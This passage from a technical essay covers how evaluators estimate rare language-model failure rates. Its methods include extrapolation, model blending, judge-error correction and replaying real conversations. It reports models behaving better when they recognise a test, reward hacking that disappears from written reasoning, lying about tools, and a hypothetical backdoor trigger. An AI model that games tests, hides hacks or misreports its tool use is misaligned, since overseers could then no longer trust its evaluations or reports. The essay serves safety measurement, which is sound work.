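Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested several Claude models on them. In most of these tests, a failure meant producing one specific harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model gives that sentence's exact probability. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

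The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The straight-line forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time.

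In a smaller experiment that was closer to an ordinary safety test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a key piece of harmful information. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the riskiest prompt in deployment would be no worse than the riskiest in the test. When the highest failure probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

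They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question, across 100,000 system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The advantage was much smaller (0.14 compared with 0.18) when no tested prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

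None of these forecasts covers more than a thousandfold increase in prompts. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion prompts would be a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked the method at that scale.

### Blending a model with a less safe one

An evaluator can also keep the prompt fixed and vary the model. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the token scores of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with those of a less safe variant, in proportions ranging from all variant to all original. The blended model complied with harmful requests less often as the original's share rose. Once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line, so they fitted a line to those blends and extended it to the original model to estimate its compliance rate.

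To check the method, Pernice and Aranguri ran the original model 100,000 times on each harmful request. Among the requests it had never complied with in 100 runs, they tried to predict which would produce at least one failure in 100,000. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a request that produces a failure than to one that doesn't. By this measure, the line fit matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. It also beat importance sampling, but they didn't tune the unsafe variant they sampled from, whereas Angell and colleagues did.

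The 30-fold saving thus applies to ranking requests by whether they ever fail. It doesn't show how accurately the method estimates failure rates, because the ranking would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The two groups of requests are also imperfectly separated, because a request with a failure rate of one in 100,000 may well produce no failures in 100,000 runs.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested the rates themselves, using versions of Qwen3-8B that completed short pieces of code. With about 1,000 labeled runs, a line through four blends was typically off by a factor of 2.1 from a direct count. Their own method, ALE, was off by a factor of 1.35 with the same number of labels. It spends all of them on one blend and gets the slope from the token probabilities of the failures found there. If $p_\alpha(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ at blend $\alpha$, the failure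 rate $P(\alpha)$ is the sum of $p_\alpha(y)$ over all failing responses, so

$$\frac{d \ln P(\alpha)}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d \ln p_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha} \;\middle|\; y \text{ is a failure}\right].$$

Each failure therefore helps to estimate both the rate and how fast it changes.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. All 41 targets had at least five failures in the direct count, so the accuracy at lower rates is unknown. Accuracy also depends on the choice of blend. When Reichherzer and colleagues measured slightly farther toward the less safe end, where the line begins to bend, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three.

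They also applied importance sampling to the same runs, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The table shows four of the harder coding targets. Its last column gives the share of the target model's failures whose exact code also appeared among the less safe blend's failures.

| True failure rate | Extrapolated rate ÷ true rate | Reweighted rate ÷ true rate | Failures the blend reproduced |
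|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| 0.009% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |

Reweighting gave more accurate estimates than extrapolation when the blend failed in the same ways as the target model, but its estimates were far too low when the blend failed differently. Extrapolation avoided the largest errors. An evaluator can't know the values in the last column in advance.

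### The spread of prompts or the spread of outputs

Pernice and Aranguri suggest that Jones and colleagues' scaling law may reflect how much prompts in a dataset differ in harmfulness, more than how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. Jones and colleagues explain the law by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as training continues. They draw the analogy because drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimization.

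The evidence seems to favor Pernice and Aranguri's reading. Jones and colleagues compared attack prompts written by two Claude models. In the example they show, the larger model's prompts were riskier, and their highest risk rose faster as the number of prompts grew. The curve depends on who writes the prompts, so a laboratory can't use one measured on jailbreak attempts to predict risk with ordinary users.

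Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread of prompts openly. Their method, SABER, assumes that failure probabilities across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If attackers break a share $A(n)$ of prompts within $n$ attempts each, the forecast for $N$ attempts is

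$$A(N) \approx 1 - \big(1 - A(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

where $a$ comes from the fitted distribution. If attackers break 60% of prompts within 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

SABER used 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to predict the share that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Extrapolating directly from each request's observed success rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, partly because that method assigns zero chance of success to any request that failed all 100 times. The true shares were between 72% and 100%, so this was a test on common failures. Feng and colleagues note that the fitted curve is specific to the chosen set of prompts and may differ for another set.

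Dependence on the prompts is acceptable if the evaluator wants the failure rate over a stated distribution of prompts. Pernice and Aranguri call the two approaches complementary, which seems right. Blending estimates the failure probability on a known prompt when failures are too rare to sample, while Jones and colleagues' method forecasts the probabilities on prompts not yet drawn. A laboratory could use estimates from blending as inputs to the forecast, but errors in those estimates would then carry over into it.

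### When the curve breaks

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of Jones and colleagues' work, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is farther down. The comparison also shows the risk of extrapolating, because in summer many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply with depth.

Extrapolating a curve can give the wrong rate if rare failures have a different cause from common ones. This happened in the second row of the table above. The task was to convert a file safely, and the less safe versions of the model often failed by loading the file with an unsafe function. In every failure counted directly for the safer version, the model used the safe function but didn't handle the error that a malicious file caused. The extrapolated rate was about eight times too low. For another version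 with the same kind of failure, the estimate was only 14% too low, which was probably luck.

A deliberate trigger is harder to detect. Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one prompt in 10,000 contains it. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the phrase, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts will almost certainly include it. The failure probabilities on the other prompts give no information about the trigger, so neither recalibrating the forecast nor choosing another curve would help. Blending the model with an older version could even be misleading, because the blend would respond to the trigger less often if the trigger came from the latest training.

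Schwarzer and Niekum show what happens when a test leaves out a group of prompts, using a game where a small model must keep a password secret. In one example, the tested prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, while the larger set also contained a few optimized attacks. Extrapolating the line gave the worst prompt a 35% chance of succeeding, but the actual figure was 93%.

One proposal is to train models so that their failures are easier to forecast. Such training reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only 1.4-fold for one with 8 billion. The training prompts included optimized attacks of the same kind, so the results don't show that the method would help with an unknown trigger.

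An evaluator can check for a smooth bend by first forecasting over a shorter distance, such as from 1,000 prompts to 10,000, and then running the 10,000. The larger run would also have a 63% chance of including a trigger that appears in one prompt in 10,000. Comparing the extrapolated rate with an importance-sampling estimate from the same runs takes less compute, and a large gap is a warning. But in the second row of the table, the two estimates differed only threefold, and both were far too low.

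Plain trials of the target model check the forecast more directly, and catching a large error takes far fewer trials than measuring the rate. Suppose the forecast failure rate is 0.01%, and the evaluator runs 3,000 independent trials. If the forecast is right, the chance of two or more failures is about 4%. If the true rate is ten times higher, that chance is 80%. These trials would almost certainly miss a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, so the evaluator would have to search for it by other means, such as red teaming or examining the training data.

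## Errors that remain when the noise is gone

Most of the methods described so far reduce how much an estimate scatters around its average. They don't move that average closer to the true failure rate if the judge misreads transcripts, the test uses the wrong situations, or the model behaves differently when tested. A very large test with one of these faults gives a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

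### A judge's mistakes at low failure rates

Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. A million runs contain 100 failures. The judge flags 90 of them along with about 1,000 harmless runs, so only about 8% of the flagged runs are failures, and the flag rate is about eleven times the true failure rate.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other models, calls the underlying mistake the base-rate fallacy. When harmful events are rare, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* tests its monitors at a base rate of 8%. At that rate, about 99% of the flags raised by the judge in the example would be correct.

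False alarms also make improvements harder to detect. If a new version halves the failure rate, flags per million runs fall by only 4%, from 1,090 to 1,045. With these flag rates, the earlier sample-size formula requires about 8.3 million runs per model to detect the halving, compared with about 471,000 for a perfect judge.

Even 8.3 million runs are enough only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions. If the new version's writing style raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.1045%, both versions would be flagged equally often, and the evaluator could not detect the improvement with any number of runs.

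If a judge catches 90% of failures and flags none in $n$ runs, the misses raise the 95% upper bound on the failure rate only from $3/n$ to about $3.3/n$. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe runs, a model that never fails still has a 95% chance of at least one flag in 3,000 runs.

Different judges err in different directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, by a ratio as high as twenty to one for Fanar. ChatGPT raised false alarms more often than it missed violations. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from rating some answers, disproportionately the bad ones.

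*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked an older judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, against human labels for 855 responses from agents with long-term memory. The judge missed only 2 of the 177 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 112 of the 678 safe ones, or about one in six. This made the unsafe rate appear to be 34% when it was 21%. At a true failure rate of 0.01%, a judge with the same error rates would raise about 1,700 false alarms for every failure it caught.

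### What it takes to correct the flag rate

Let $s$ be the share of failures that the judge catches and $a$ the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The flag rate $f$ depends on the failure rate $p$, and solving for $p$ gives the standard correction:

$$f = s\,p + a\,(1-p), \qquad \hat p = \frac{\hat f - \hat a}{\hat s - \hat a}.$$

Rogan and Gladen proposed this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models, estimating $s$ and $a$ from transcripts that people have labeled. With $n$ judged runs, $m_0$ labeled harmless transcripts and $m_1$ labeled failures, the variance is approximately

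$$\frac{1}{(s-a)^2}\left(\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right).$$

Adding judged runs shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues point out that once there are many judged runs, the precision depends only on the number of human labels. In one of their examples, about 200 labels narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, which is adequate for a common outcome.

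If the failure rate is 0.01%, estimating it to within 20% with the judge in the example would take about 12 million labeled harmless transcripts, even with unlimited judged runs. People could reach the same precision without any judge by reading 960,000 random transcripts.

With a more affordable 10,000 labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.035 percentage points, or 3.5 times the true rate. The labeled set contains ten false alarms on average. About 42% of the time it contains eleven or more, which makes the corrected failure rate negative.

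*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalog. For one catalog, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three labeled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labeling form also showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the human labels toward it and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

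The evaluator can instead test only whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts this limit into one on the flag rate and makes it stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge. This protects against approving an unsafe model, but at low rates it also rejects nearly all safe models. By the paper's formula, with 10,000 labeled harmless transcripts and unlimited judged runs, a model that never failed would pass a limit of 0.01% only about 5% of the time.

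Reusing one labeled set for several models requires fewer labels, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this assumes the judge errs equally often on each model. When failures are rare, as in the writing-style example, a tiny difference in the judge's error rates between models can hide a real improvement.

Having people read every flagged transcript seems much better. This removes the false alarms, so detecting the halving takes about 523,000 runs per model instead of 8.3 million, and people read only about 1,100 transcripts in total. It doesn't recover the failures the judge missed, and reading random unflagged transcripts is a poor way to find them because only about one in 100,000 contains a failure. The evaluator can instead measure the judge's detection rate on failures from a less safe model, provided those are about as easy to detect.

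### Replaying real conversations

Even with a perfect judge, a test that finds no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment unless some assumption links the test to deployment. Kaur points out that the model might fail only in situations that are very common in use but almost absent from the test.

A developer with an existing product can get representative situations from its own users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

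1. Pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grader model count each known kind, and use its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real traffic and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. It included only users who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files.

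The main comparison was with the "challenging prompts" OpenAI uses in its system cards, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a category's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 54%.

Those percentages are 12 and 7 of the same 13 cases. The simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was right, so an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 6%. Three of the six errors for the challenging prompts came from extremist content, where every model had scored zero failures, so the prompts gave no direction. Including the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

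The forecast rates were fairly accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would match GPT-5.2's (p = 0.66). The table shows five of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
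|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The overall score depends mostly on the common categories, where an excellent forecast for lying about tools and a bad one for fabricated facts nearly canceled out. Williams and colleagues note that the simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. That is encouraging, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

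In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. Luck can't explain the error. At the real rate, 100,000 replies would contain about 35 cases, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is less than one in a billion.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any remaining gap came from the simulated environment, since the model and the conversations were right. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without the error it introduced, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main fault, which they have since fixed, was that the simulation used a different sampling pipeline from the product. Unrealistic tools are harder to fix, because a tool's answer depends on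 files and websites that may have changed.

For coding agents, another model imitated the tools, with access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. A model shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the imitating model had none of this help.

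Step 5 checks the forecasts against the same grader's verdicts on real traffic, so it can't reveal mistakes that the grader makes in both the forecasts and the real traffic. This matters most for the rarest categories. Extremist content appeared in at most five of every 100,000 replies, a rate that a few false alarms per 100,000 could produce.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed in advance, the limit is higher, about one in 35,000. Even that limit assumes the automated search detects every new kind with at least ten examples among 700,000 replies. A million replayed conversations would have a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

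Replaying old conversations also assumes that people will use the new model as they used the old one. Real rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, partly because OpenAI adjusted its system prompts. The method also simulates only the next reply, so it could miss a failure that develops over several exchanges.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. The average error was 2.4-fold with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's own data.

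### Models that recognize a test

A model can also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the runs it classifies as real and never fails on those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate is 0.01% in testing and 0.95% in use. It would complete 3,000 test runs without a failure 74% of the time, and the evaluator would then report an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate.

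Recent models can usually distinguish conventional tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues had a copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts from the same model came from tests. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

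Being able to recognize a test when asked is different from thinking about it during the test. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of such tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The model reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of those runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones on every measure.

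These figures don't show how much the model's behavior changed. Monitors that read the model's reasoning judged that awareness of the test influenced decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations, but those judgments aren't enough to calculate a corrected failure rate. Apollo had the same problem with its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Kaur argues that if a model switches to a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all the tests together can reveal no more about the model than that strategy reveals.

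Realistic conversations are therefore valuable even when they produce few failures. But models may rarely suspect a test even when a simulation is unrealistic. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test in both real and simulated traffic. It suggests this is why suspicion was slightly lower in simulations without imitated tools, where presumably less went wrong.

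### Training that hides the evidence

Most of these measurements rely on the model's written reasoning, and training can make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training penalized signs of reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly), and the penalty also reached the model's reasoning.

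Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, so an evaluator who counted such terms would have reported a large improvement. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

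In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, but this comparison doesn't show that it caused the increase in hacking.

The same problem affects measurements of test awareness. If a model mentions tests less often after training, it may recognize them less often, or it may recognize them just as often but write about it less.

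### How far it is worth reducing noise

Reducing noise still matters despite these larger errors, because evaluators can't detect a bias until the noise is smaller than the bias. OpenAI's results support this. Detecting the 21-fold error in calculator hacking with 80% power takes about 26,000 conversations on each side of the comparison. Detecting a typical 1.5-fold error in a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 takes about 785,000 per side, more than OpenAI sampled from GPT-5.4's real traffic. Evaluators would have missed both errors in a test with 1,000 conversations.

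That reply holds only if the evaluator can compare the test with something more trustworthy, such as human labels or real traffic. If a model recognizes in every run that it is being tested, the results will agree with each other, and a smaller standard error will only make them look more convincing.

Beyond a certain point, running more trials is also a poor use of money. Suppose a biased test overestimates the failure rate by 50%. With 16 observed failures, the relative standard error is 25%, and the combined error (the square root of the squared bias plus the variance) is about 56%. With 100 failures, the combined error is still 51%. The evaluator has paid for about six times as many trials to reduce the error by five percentage points. The money would be better spent on reading flagged transcripts or making the situations more realistic.

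Running many more trials can be worthwhile when comparing two models, because some biases affect both equally. If a judge misses 30% of each model's failures, the measured ratio of their failure rates is still right. But the evaluator has to check that the judge catches the same share of failures in both models. In Google's training run, the share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 89% to 64%, so a monitor that relied on those mentions would have reported 28% fewer hacks even if the true number hadn't changed.
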